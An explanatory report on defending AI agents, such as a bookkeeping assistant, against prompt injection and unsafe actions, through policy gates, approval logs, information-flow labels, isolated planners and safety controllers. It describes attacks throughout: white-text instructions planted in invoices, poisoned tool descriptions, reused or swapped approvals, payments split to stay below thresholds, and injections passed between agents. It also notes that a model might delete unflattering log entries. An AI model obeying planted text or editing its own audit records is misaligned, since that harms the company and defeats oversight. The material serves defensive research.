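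Agents often propose an action again when they can't tell whether it worked. In 10,152 runs where the researchers left the outcome uncertain, agents did so 39.8% of the time, and 58.0% of the time when the confirmation had gone missing. The remedy is a permanent record of each approval and whether it has been used, regardless of which token carries it. The executor also sends the bank a fixed identifier with the order. If the order arrives twice, a bank that supports such identifiers returns the first result instead of paying again. If the bank does not support them, the company's own records cannot guarantee a single payment, because the connection may fail just after the bank has acted.

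### Silence, faults and the log

The payment does not go out if the finance manager does not answer, the gate cannot load its rules, the supplier database is down, or a check crashes halfway through. Engineers call this failing closed. *Before the Tool Call* requires a denial whenever the rules are unavailable or the agent's identity has expired, and Microsoft's specification for controlling agents also provides for failing closed. A gate that let requests through during a fault would give attackers a reason to cause one. The drawback is that an outage stops every payment, but Harlow Paper can wait a day for its money.

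The gate and the executor record the request, the verdict, the approver, the order's fingerprint and the bank's receipt in a log that the assistant cannot write to. If the assistant could edit the log, anyone who took over the assistant could remove the evidence. Even without an attacker, the model might remove entries that make its work look untidy. Each component should write its entry when it acts, because a report that the assistant writes afterward could omit or misstate what happened.

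These steps add little delay, far less than waiting for the finance manager. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a related design with approvals and an audited executor, in which passing requests between the two sides took under 0.2% of total running time.

### What the gate stopped in tests

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026), an independent researcher, built a gate of this kind and measured how much each part contributed. A planner proposes actions, the gate judges them, an executor runs them and an auditor reviews the log. The whole program has 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file of 17 rules. It guards a Windows computer and accepts both typed requests and command text.

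The benchmark has 313 cases. Ordinary work that the gate should allow makes up 54 of them, and 74 are openly dangerous actions, such as deleting protected files. Another 122 are attempts to bypass the gate by expressing a dangerous action in an unusual way. In 31 cases something goes wrong with an approval, such as someone altering the file after approval or reusing the approval. The last 32 test whether the gate fails closed when part of it is broken.

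Jing ran eight variants of the system, from one with no gate to the full design inside a sandbox. The table shows the five that can be compared directly. The attack success rate covers 117 of the 122 bypass cases, because Windows rejected the other five as invalid commands.

| Variant | Attack success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches forbidden text | 43.6% | 0% |
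| Full gate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate that also rechecks the file before running it | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Of the other three, one accepted only typed requests and let through 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the bypass cases could be expressed as typed requests. Another was an early control, and Jing warns against reading it as an estimate of how real models behave.

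Without a gate, 115 attacks succeeded. Text matching stopped 64 of them, the rest of the gate stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 that remained. Most of those 27 referred to a protected folder by an abbreviated name or through a link, or used Python to reach it. The gate's rules did not recognize the folder, but the sandbox still stopped these attacks because it controls which files a program can change, however the command is written.

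The table shows no effect from the gate's recheck of the file because the recheck addresses a different attack. In the 31 cases involving approvals, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

Jing counts every "ask a person" verdict as if the person had said yes. The figures therefore apply to a system that approves these requests automatically, and a company where a manager reads them should do better than 30.8%.

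The false refusals came from the sandbox alone. It initially appeared to refuse 11 of the 54 harmless tasks, but five of those refusals came from a mistake in Jing's simulation, which treated reading a file as writing to it. The remaining six give the 11.1% rate. Jing traces them to a mismatch between two lists: the gate allowed work in temporary folders that the sandbox did not let programs write to. Making the lists agree could probably fix most of these refusals. The rate is uncertain because there were only 54 tasks, and Jing's confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%.

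Jing also tested a simpler alternative: telling a model to seek explicit approval before anything dangerous and letting it judge each action. Three models each judged 150 of the cases five times. By majority vote over the five runs, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the bypass cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. They blocked almost no harmless work. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, so a company that tested such a model once would learn little about what it would do the next time.

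Those percentages probably overstate how badly the models behaved. Here too, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, although the prompt told the models to request it. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright but asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, so part of its 100% probably consists of these requests. The result still shows that a model's request for approval protects nothing unless somebody else has to answer it before the action can run.

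The study has other weaknesses. One person designed the gate, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, on a single Windows machine. Jing did fix the benchmark before testing any version of the gate on it, but a fixed list of attacks is easier to withstand than an attacker who studies the gate and adapts. The models were tested on a sample of 150 cases and the gate on all 313, so their results are only roughly comparable.

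The 7.7% for the sandbox also comes partly from a simulation. Jing later ran 94 of the bypass commands against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The near match is largely a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted that five different commands would succeed. Three of the commands that took effect only deleted files within the agent's own workspace, but one deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. The simulation had assumed that a sandbox that blocks one also blocks the other.

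Even so, there is good evidence that the sandbox matters. Jing ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and then off. Turning it off let 45 previously blocked commands run, and every command that had run with it on still ran.

The percentages mean little for the bookkeeping assistant because most of the attacks exploit the flexibility of a command line, which the assistant doesn't have. Its gate is more likely to fail because a rule is missing or a supplier record is wrong.

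### Four defects that only running the tests revealed

Jing found four faults in the gate's own code, all by running the benchmark. Reviewing the design had revealed none of them.

A programming error made the gate crash on two kinds of typed request. Because the gate failed closed, it denied every request that crashed it, so it looked stricter even though part of it had stopped working. A company that measured only blocked attacks would have counted this as an improvement.

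The log lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. It had been complete in the ordinary tests, which ran one case at a time. Making each process wait its turn stopped the losses, but writes then took about 4.5 times as long.

Another fault, similar to the changed account number, appeared in an early version that tied the approval to a fingerprint of the request rather than of the file that would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace it and have the executor run the replacement. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file that Jing had put there. After the fix, none of the seven replacements ran.

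Finally, approvals could be reused. The log entry for a reused approval looked like the entry for any other approved action, and Jing found the flaw only by trying an old approval a second time. The gate had been blocking 77.8% of such attempts, and making approvals strictly single-use raised this to 100%.

The bookkeeping company can copy these tests with a small sum and its own account. It can approve a one-euro payment and change the account number before the payment leaves, send the same order twice, or shut down the supplier database and see whether any payments still go through. It should also check that ordinary payments still work, since a gate that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

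### Who sets the limits

If a single list of rules determines what the gate permits, whoever edits that list has a great deal of power. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) divides the decision among four variables that different parties control, and the model controls none of them.

| Variable | What it limits | Who sets it | For the Harlow payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The operator's policy | The payment tool is on the list |
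| Intent | How much this task may change | Whoever starts the task | An employee's request may make changes, but an overnight check may only read |
| Impact | How much this call would change | The tool's author | A payment counts as a change |
| Clearance | Whether this particular resource is permitted | An outside service | The company's finance system confirms the supplier and the amount |

Intent and impact each take a value of 0 for reading, 1 for changing something, or 2 for the most drastic actions, such as deletion. The gate allows a call if the tool is in scope, the impact does not exceed the intent or any cap on that tool, and the outside service approves the call. If that service does not respond, the gate denies the call.

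The intent variable is the most useful addition. If the assistant reads an invoice containing a planted instruction during an overnight check, the instruction cannot cause a payment, however persuasive it is, because the task started at level 0. But the scale is too coarse to distinguish a payment of 20 euros from one of 4,000, so in practice nearly all the payment rules described earlier would go into clearance.

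Whether the gate still works when one variable is compromised, as Guerin and Guerin say it does, depends on the variable. When Xu and colleagues tested a different gate with tools that change things deliberately mislabeled as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action, compared with none when the labels were correct. If the payment tool's developer gave it an impact of 0 by mistake, the overnight check could make payments unless clearance blocked them. For command-line tools, KAIJU estimates impact by matching text patterns, the method that let through 43.6% of the attacks in Jing's tests. Guerin and Guerin measured the gate's speed and accuracy but did not attack it, so nobody yet knows how well it resists attack.

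They also hide the gate's verdicts from the model. A blocked call looks like any other failure, so the model can't keep varying the call until one gets past the rules. But this also prevents an honest agent from learning what it did wrong. Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 of 100 attacked tasks without an explanation of the refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan. For the bookkeeping assistant, explanations seem worth the risk, because knowing that the amount must match the purchase order doesn't help an attacker who can't change the purchase order. Hiding the reasons makes more sense if a gate relies on spotting suspicious text.

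### When agents approve one another

Accountants have long required that one person prepare a payment and another approve it. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that this separation of duties breaks down when both are AI agents, because one agent can have another approve its request. In Kovrr's example, one agent is allowed to draft payment instructions, another to check their format, and a third to submit whatever passes the check. Each permission seems limited, but together the three agents can pay anyone, a power nobody decided to grant them. Kovrr sells software for overseeing AI systems and offers no test results, but its reasoning is sound.

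The objection applies to approval requests that an agent answers, but not to fixed rules, which return the same verdict whichever agent proposes the action. Jing's figures already assume the worst case, in which every approval request is granted. The full gate still stopped about 69% of the bypass attacks, because it denied them without asking for approval.

A second model used as an approver adds less protection than it seems to. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, warns that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, and that agents reinforce one another's errors. If white text in an invoice fools the assistant, it may well fool an approver that uses the same model and reads the same invoice. An approver that sees only the payment order and the purchase order is safer, because the planted text never reaches it.

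Kovrr's remedy is to put the identities that propose actions and those that approve them in separate tiers, with no chain of delegation between them. At the bookkeeping company, the finance manager could approve payments from a phone that neither the assistant nor any agent it can call has access to. The same separation should cover the supplier records. If the assistant could ask a "records agent" to change Harlow Paper's account number and then request a payment, the payment would pass every check at the gate.

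A single agent can also combine permitted actions into something the company has forbidden. It could split the 1,840 euros into two payments of 920, each below the threshold for asking the manager. A daily limit per supplier would catch that, but somebody has to think of each such combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a more general approach, in which the system tracks what earlier actions have contributed and shows the approver the combined result of allowing the next one. When used as a gate, this approach sharply reduced the number of unsafe actions that ran.

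Tracking becomes harder when the other agent belongs to another company. For example, Harlow Paper's own agent might email the assistant to agree on a higher price. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that such interactions can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address. The bookkeeping company cannot inspect Harlow's agent or its instructions, but it can prevent the agents' agreement from changing the purchase order. The gate would then block payment at the higher price until an employee entered that price in the order.

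## Keeping untrusted content away from the planning model

A policy gate checks whether the company's rules allow a payment, but not why the assistant proposed it. Suppose an employee asks whether anyone has paid the electricity bill, and the assistant reads the invoices in the mailbox. One is from a stationery firm that is on file but has not delivered its goods. It contains an instruction in white text for any AI system to pay the 900 euros at once. The amount matches the purchase order and is below the threshold for asking the finance manager, and nobody has paid the invoice before. The gate therefore allows the payment, although nobody at the company asked for it.

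The company could add a rule about deliveries, but an attacker would then look for another harmful payment that the rules permit. There will usually be one, because a gate has to allow many actions for the assistant to be useful. The alternative is to build the system so that text in an invoice cannot influence which action the model proposes.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six patterns limits what an agent can do.

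### From a fixed menu to a fixed plan

The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a switch statement, the programming construct that picks one branch from a list. If the bookkeeping assistant worked this way, the question about the electricity bill would lead the model to choose "show payment status", and ordinary code would look up the answer and display it. The white text would never reach the model. But the model also couldn't check which of three invoices is overdue and then pay that one, because it would need the result of the first action to choose the second.

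The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text. For the bookkeeping assistant, a question about the electricity bill would produce a plan with no payment, so the stationery firm's trick would fail. A request to pay Harlow Paper would still be risky if the model took the account number from the invoice.

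Map-reduce places tighter limits on what can be returned. A separate model reads each document and answers in a form too narrow to hold an instruction, such as yes or no to "is this an invoice?" A later step uses only those answers. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but sending a real invoice would have the same result.

Context minimization mainly guards against malicious text in the user's prompt. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. Most later work builds on the other two patterns, a split between two models and a version of plan-then-execute in which the plan is a computer program.

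### A planner and a quarantined model

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between the two models.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of Harlow Paper's latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores its output as $VAR2. Finally, the planner outputs "Here is the summary: $VAR2", and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the message, so the planner never receives any of the email's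 text.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can verify that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner. Without an exception like this, the planner could never base a decision on what an email contains.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can reach the planner by persuading an employee to paste in a paragraph from a website.

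### Which actions run, and with what values

The split has a more basic gap, because false data can cause harm even when every step runs as planned. Suppose the planner decides to find the account number on Harlow Paper's invoice and pay 1,840 euros to it. If a thief has forged the invoice, the quarantined model correctly reports the thief's account number, the controller puts it into the payment, and the thief receives the money.

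Security researchers distinguish a program's control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, from its data flow, meaning which values those actions use. Keeping untrusted content away from the planner protects control flow because the planner cannot follow instructions it never sees. It cannot protect data flow in the same way, because the system reads the invoice to get values from it, and the separation does not limit where those values can go.

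Planted instructions can still influence the quarantined model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of an email containing an instruction for the model to return an empty summary, which the planner then sends to the right person.

### CaMeL: a program whose values carry tags

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds protection for data flow. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, it calls the quarantined model like any other function. A simple program for the Harlow payment might look like this:

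```
invoice = latest_invoice("Harlow Paper")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The tag on "account" shows that the quarantined model extracted the number from an emailed invoice. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for "pay" could deny any call whose account number came from an email, which would stop this program at its last line.

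The planner writes the whole program before it sees any results, so it needs to know in advance what form each tool's output will take. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this information to every tool description in their tests before CaMeL agents worked reasonably well.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, examines the program before it runs. It follows the tags through every possible path and rejects the program if any path breaks a rule, such as one that forbids payments with an untrusted recipient or amount. It would reject the Harlow program before anyone opened the mailbox. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic step. Of 28 CaMeL security policies for a standard set of test tasks, CaMeLoT could check 22 in advance. The other six depend on facts that are known only when the program runs.

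After rejecting a plan, CaMeLoT shows the planner the offending path and asks for a corrected program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives up instead, because a planner that keeps getting feedback could revise an unsafe plan until it passes. That seems overcautious if the attacker is someone who wrote an invoice. No tool has run before the plan is rejected, so the feedback contains nothing from the invoice. The worry makes more sense if the company distrusts the planner itself.

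### How labels combine

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that replaces CaMeL's separate policies with a few general rules about labels. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The labels have an order, written ⊑:

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Data may move up this order but not down. Trusted data can go anywhere that untrusted data can, and public data anywhere that secret data can. When the system computes something from several inputs, the result gets the least upper bound of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as each of them. For example:

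(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

A report that combines the company's secret ledger with a public web page is therefore both untrusted and secret. Summarizing or reformatting it makes no difference. A model's output gets the least upper bound of everything in its input, since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the answer. (Girrens and Wang draw the integrity order the other way up, with untrusted at the bottom, and their rules have the same effect.)

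A tool call with real consequences may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. If ℓ₀ is the label on the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the arguments, the rule is:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, anything)

Here is how the rule applies to the Harlow payment if the company treats its own records as trusted, invoices as untrusted, and both as secret. In both versions, the decision to pay comes from the employee's request, which is trusted and public.

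| | Account number from the invoice | Account number from the supplier file |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| Account number | (U, H) | (T, H) |
| Amount, from the purchase order | (T, H) | (T, H) |
| Least upper bound | (U, H) | (T, H) |
| Result | Blocked | Allowed |

The rule blocks the payment in the first column even if the invoice is genuine and the number on it is correct. It also blocks a legitimate payment if the program takes the amount from the invoice instead of the purchase order. FIDES can relax the rule for individual arguments. For example, it can require a message's recipient to be trusted but not its text.

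Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for a payment, because the bank and Harlow Paper have to learn some of the company's secrets. FIDES can instead label each value with the set of people allowed to read it. A value computed from two others can be read only by people in both sets. A call may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This rule also closes the leak through the payment's reference line, because a salary that only the finance staff may read cannot be sent to Harlow Paper.

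Some legitimate tasks are still difficult. For example, Harlow Paper may have three open purchase orders, with the number of the right one printed on the invoice. That number is untrusted, and so is anything the system looks up with it. FIDES partly solves this by letting the planner restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item on a list, and recording the restriction in the label. The company can then choose to act on such an answer, because a choice among three order numbers can't contain a planted sentence. A dishonest supplier could still get the wrong one of its three orders paid.

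Untrusted data can also influence whether an action happens. A program might contain the step "if the invoice is due today, pay it". Girrens and Wang's system gives everything inside such a step the same label as its condition. It would therefore block the payment even if the account number and amount came from the company's own files.

FIDES protects secrets less strictly than this. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because the stricter rule would forbid nearly every action visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything secret.

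### What the labels stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in four settings, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The percentages show how many tasks were completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
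| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack, with or without the rest of FIDES. But once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, the checks block it from doing anything important afterward. FIDES recovers some of this lost usefulness. Whenever a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable, as Willison suggested, so that the planner's context stays trusted and the planner can keep making calls.

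FIDES still completed only about half of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nearly all of them. Many of the failures were unavoidable because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others came from GPT-4o mixing up its variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

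The zeros for successful attacks need careful interpretation because Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a real company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also inspected the attacks that the benchmark scored as successful and discounted some, including harmless messages that the policy allowed.

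### Agents that use a screen

All these designs assume tools with clear names and arguments. A computer-use agent instead works from a screenshot, then clicks or types. It normally takes a new screenshot after every click, so text planted on a web page can mislead it at each step. An isolated planner has to plan the whole task without seeing the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible with CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL. The planner writes one long program meant to handle everything the screen might show. At each point, the program has the quarantined model describe the screen, checks whether the description matches an expectation such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes one of several branches that the planner wrote in advance. These programs are much longer than CaMeL's programs for typed tools, which take named arguments of fixed types.

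| Average per plan | CaMeL with typed tools | CaMeL-NOVA with a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a plan are fallbacks that never run, but they still matter. With a generic prompt that did not tell the planner to check the screen before acting, the system solved 11 of 60 tasks in three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

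Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure is generous because it counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, and a user who wants an agent to book a flight cannot let it try five times and keep the best result. By that measure, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of 109 tasks. The 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense. On the first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of the 109, or 28%.

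The planner seems to be the bottleneck. With three quite different models reading the screen, CaMeL-NOVA's success rates after five attempts were all between 65% and 68% on the same 60 tasks. Better planners may therefore close some of the gap. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner after every step, did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many.

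Someone who controls part of the screen can still deceive the model that reads it, and so make the program take a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Rules about labels are hard to apply here, because a click at certain coordinates could pay a bill or close a window, and the call doesn't show which.

### Agents that remember

Many agents keep notes between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks on Monday for the details of an Acme invoice, and the agent saves them. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. If the planner reads the saved text, an instruction planted on Monday takes effect on Tuesday, when no one would connect it to the email. Even if the planner doesn't read the text, the thief's account number looks like the company's own data unless the system recorded where it came from.

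The SPA system saves each result with its labels. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description it wrote on Monday, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". The program can retrieve the value itself when it runs, and the value keeps its untrusted label. With the label checks turned off, later plans retrieved the right stored item in 95.4% of cases where one existed, so the agent could usually use its memory without showing the planner the contents.

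The label checks left many more tasks unfinished. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, planning before reading anything limited attackers to four successes in 949 attempts. Adding the checks eliminated those four successes but cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

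The labels are still worth having because only they deal with false account numbers, which are a bigger threat than planted instructions to a company that pays invoices. The benchmark's attacks are mostly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already defeats, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it hardly tests attacks that lie dormant in memory.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An isolated planner still reads the name and description of every tool, so whoever writes a description can give the planner instructions directly. For example, an outside supplier of a currency converter could use the tool's description to tell the planner to call it before every payment and include the account balance.

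SPA has an optional mode, based on an earlier system called ACE, that keeps these descriptions from the planner. A model first uses only the user's request to work out what tools the task would need. The planner writes its program for these imaginary tools, and a later step matches each one to a real tool. If a match fails, the task stops.

Matches failed in about three quarters of the tests, and SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks in this mode even without label checks. A stronger model might do better, but this is still a research idea. It is easier for the bookkeeping company to write the descriptions of its three tools itself and not install anyone else's tools.

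### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. They built a system with one agent to read a database, another to send messages, and a coordinator that instructs both. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A line planted in the database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside email address as well.

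The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans, but the coordinator inserted the summary, including the planted line, into its instruction to the messaging agent. A CaMeL agent trusts its user, and the messaging agent's user is the coordinator. The messaging agent's planner therefore treated the planted line as part of the request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

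The remedy is to give agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The other carries data as named variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving planner cannot look inside. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains something a tool returned. At the bookkeeping company, the assistant could tell a records agent to "file the attached invoice" but could not paste the invoice into the instruction.

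Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, making 949 attacks on each of five models in each setup. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the two channels. They used no data-flow policies, so these figures cover only hijacked plans. Results also varied widely between models. Without any defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks may just be too weak for GPT-5.5, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model.

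Better models lost less performance. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

### Commands with unpredictable effects

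Labels are hardest to apply when an agent can use a command line. A shell command may start a script that starts other programs, so the text of the command does not reliably show which files it will read or where it will send data.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out the labels while the command runs. The shell runs each command in a sandbox, records every file it opens and routes all its network traffic through a checkpoint. The command's label is the least upper bound of the labels on the agent's context, any stored variables in the command, every file it has opened and every site it has contacted. FLOWSH checks each network request against this label before sending it, because data can't be recalled once it has been sent. File changes go into a temporary layer, and FLOWSH copies them to the real disk only after the command has finished and passed the check.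 It also stores labels with the files themselves, so a file from an untrusted website is still treated as untrusted later.

In one example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published work. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison program, which would send the design to an attacker. FLOWSH lets the agent download and search the papers freely. It intervenes only when a command influenced by the untrusted paper would change protected files or send out the design.

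Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on the assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the planted text reached it. With GPT-6.2 Sol, none of 40 attacks succeeded under FLOWSH, while all 51 succeeded under a permissive sandbox. The next table shows how much ordinary work each setup completed when nobody was available to approve exceptions.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
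|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Typical sandbox for coding agents | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Labels on the agent only | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Tracking what each command reads works much better than treating all command output as untrusted and secret. As one would expect, FLOWSH did worse on office tasks that involved untrusted data, completing 12 of 33 runs, compared with all 18 runs that used only trusted data. With a person to approve exceptions, it completed 88.2% of office tasks overall.

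In these tests, FLOWSH let a command send secret data anywhere as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted, assuming the user must have wanted it. This rule is reasonable if planted text is the only danger, but a model that misunderstands a request or pursues its own goal can leak the same data without an attacker. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove this permission, though doing so leads to more interruptions and fewer completed tasks.

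## Separate safety controllers in robots and industrial plants

FLOWSH can hold an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until they pass a check. A robot arm has no such layer, and software cannot undo a collision with a person. Physical systems also keep moving while a check runs, so even a correct refusal is useless if it comes too late. Long before language models existed, engineers dealt with both problems by putting a small, fast safety controller between the part that decides and the actuators, the motors and valves that change the physical world. A policy gate for payments works on the same principle, but it can wait hours for a finance manager's approval.

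### When a robot has to brake

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 2 meters per second. Its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between the moment a sensor detects an obstacle and the moment the brakes take hold. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance the robot needs to stop is:

d = vt + v²/2a = (2 × 0.1) + (2² / 8) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m

The safety controller must therefore start braking when an obstacle is 0.7 meters ahead, whatever the model has planned. A plan to swerve at half a meter may be good, but if the swerve fails, the robot will be too close to stop in time.

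A language model should be kept out of this decision because of the delay it would add. If it took one second to answer, the robot would need 2.5 meters to stop. With worn brakes that manage only 2 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 1.2 meters, and a controller set to brake at 0.7 meters would brake too late. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 0.9 meters in the 0.6 seconds the robot normally takes to stop, so the controller has to trigger braking when they are 1.6 meters away.

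### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published Simplex, a general design for such systems. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

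The complex controller normally runs the system. Before a command takes effect, the switch computes what state the command could lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the switch rejects it and the simple controller takes over. For the warehouse robot, the simple controller only brakes, and the recoverable states are those in which the nearest obstacle is at least one stopping distance away.

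As Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a command of unknown quality is safe to execute as long as the resulting state stays within the margin. The switch therefore does not have to judge whether the command is correct, which is often impossible. The unverified part can even be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a surgical patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

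Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and if the simple controller always runs on time. It is attractive for AI because it requires no analysis of the complex controller. Some related methods do require such analysis. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that one of them needs a Lyapunov function (a mathematical certificate that the system will settle down) for the main controller, and that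 such functions are hard to find for controllers that learn.

### Shielding

Unlike Simplex, which hands over control, a shield can correct a single action and leave the rest to the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous.

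A shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after it and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both cases, engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave.

The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 liter flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learner tries to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

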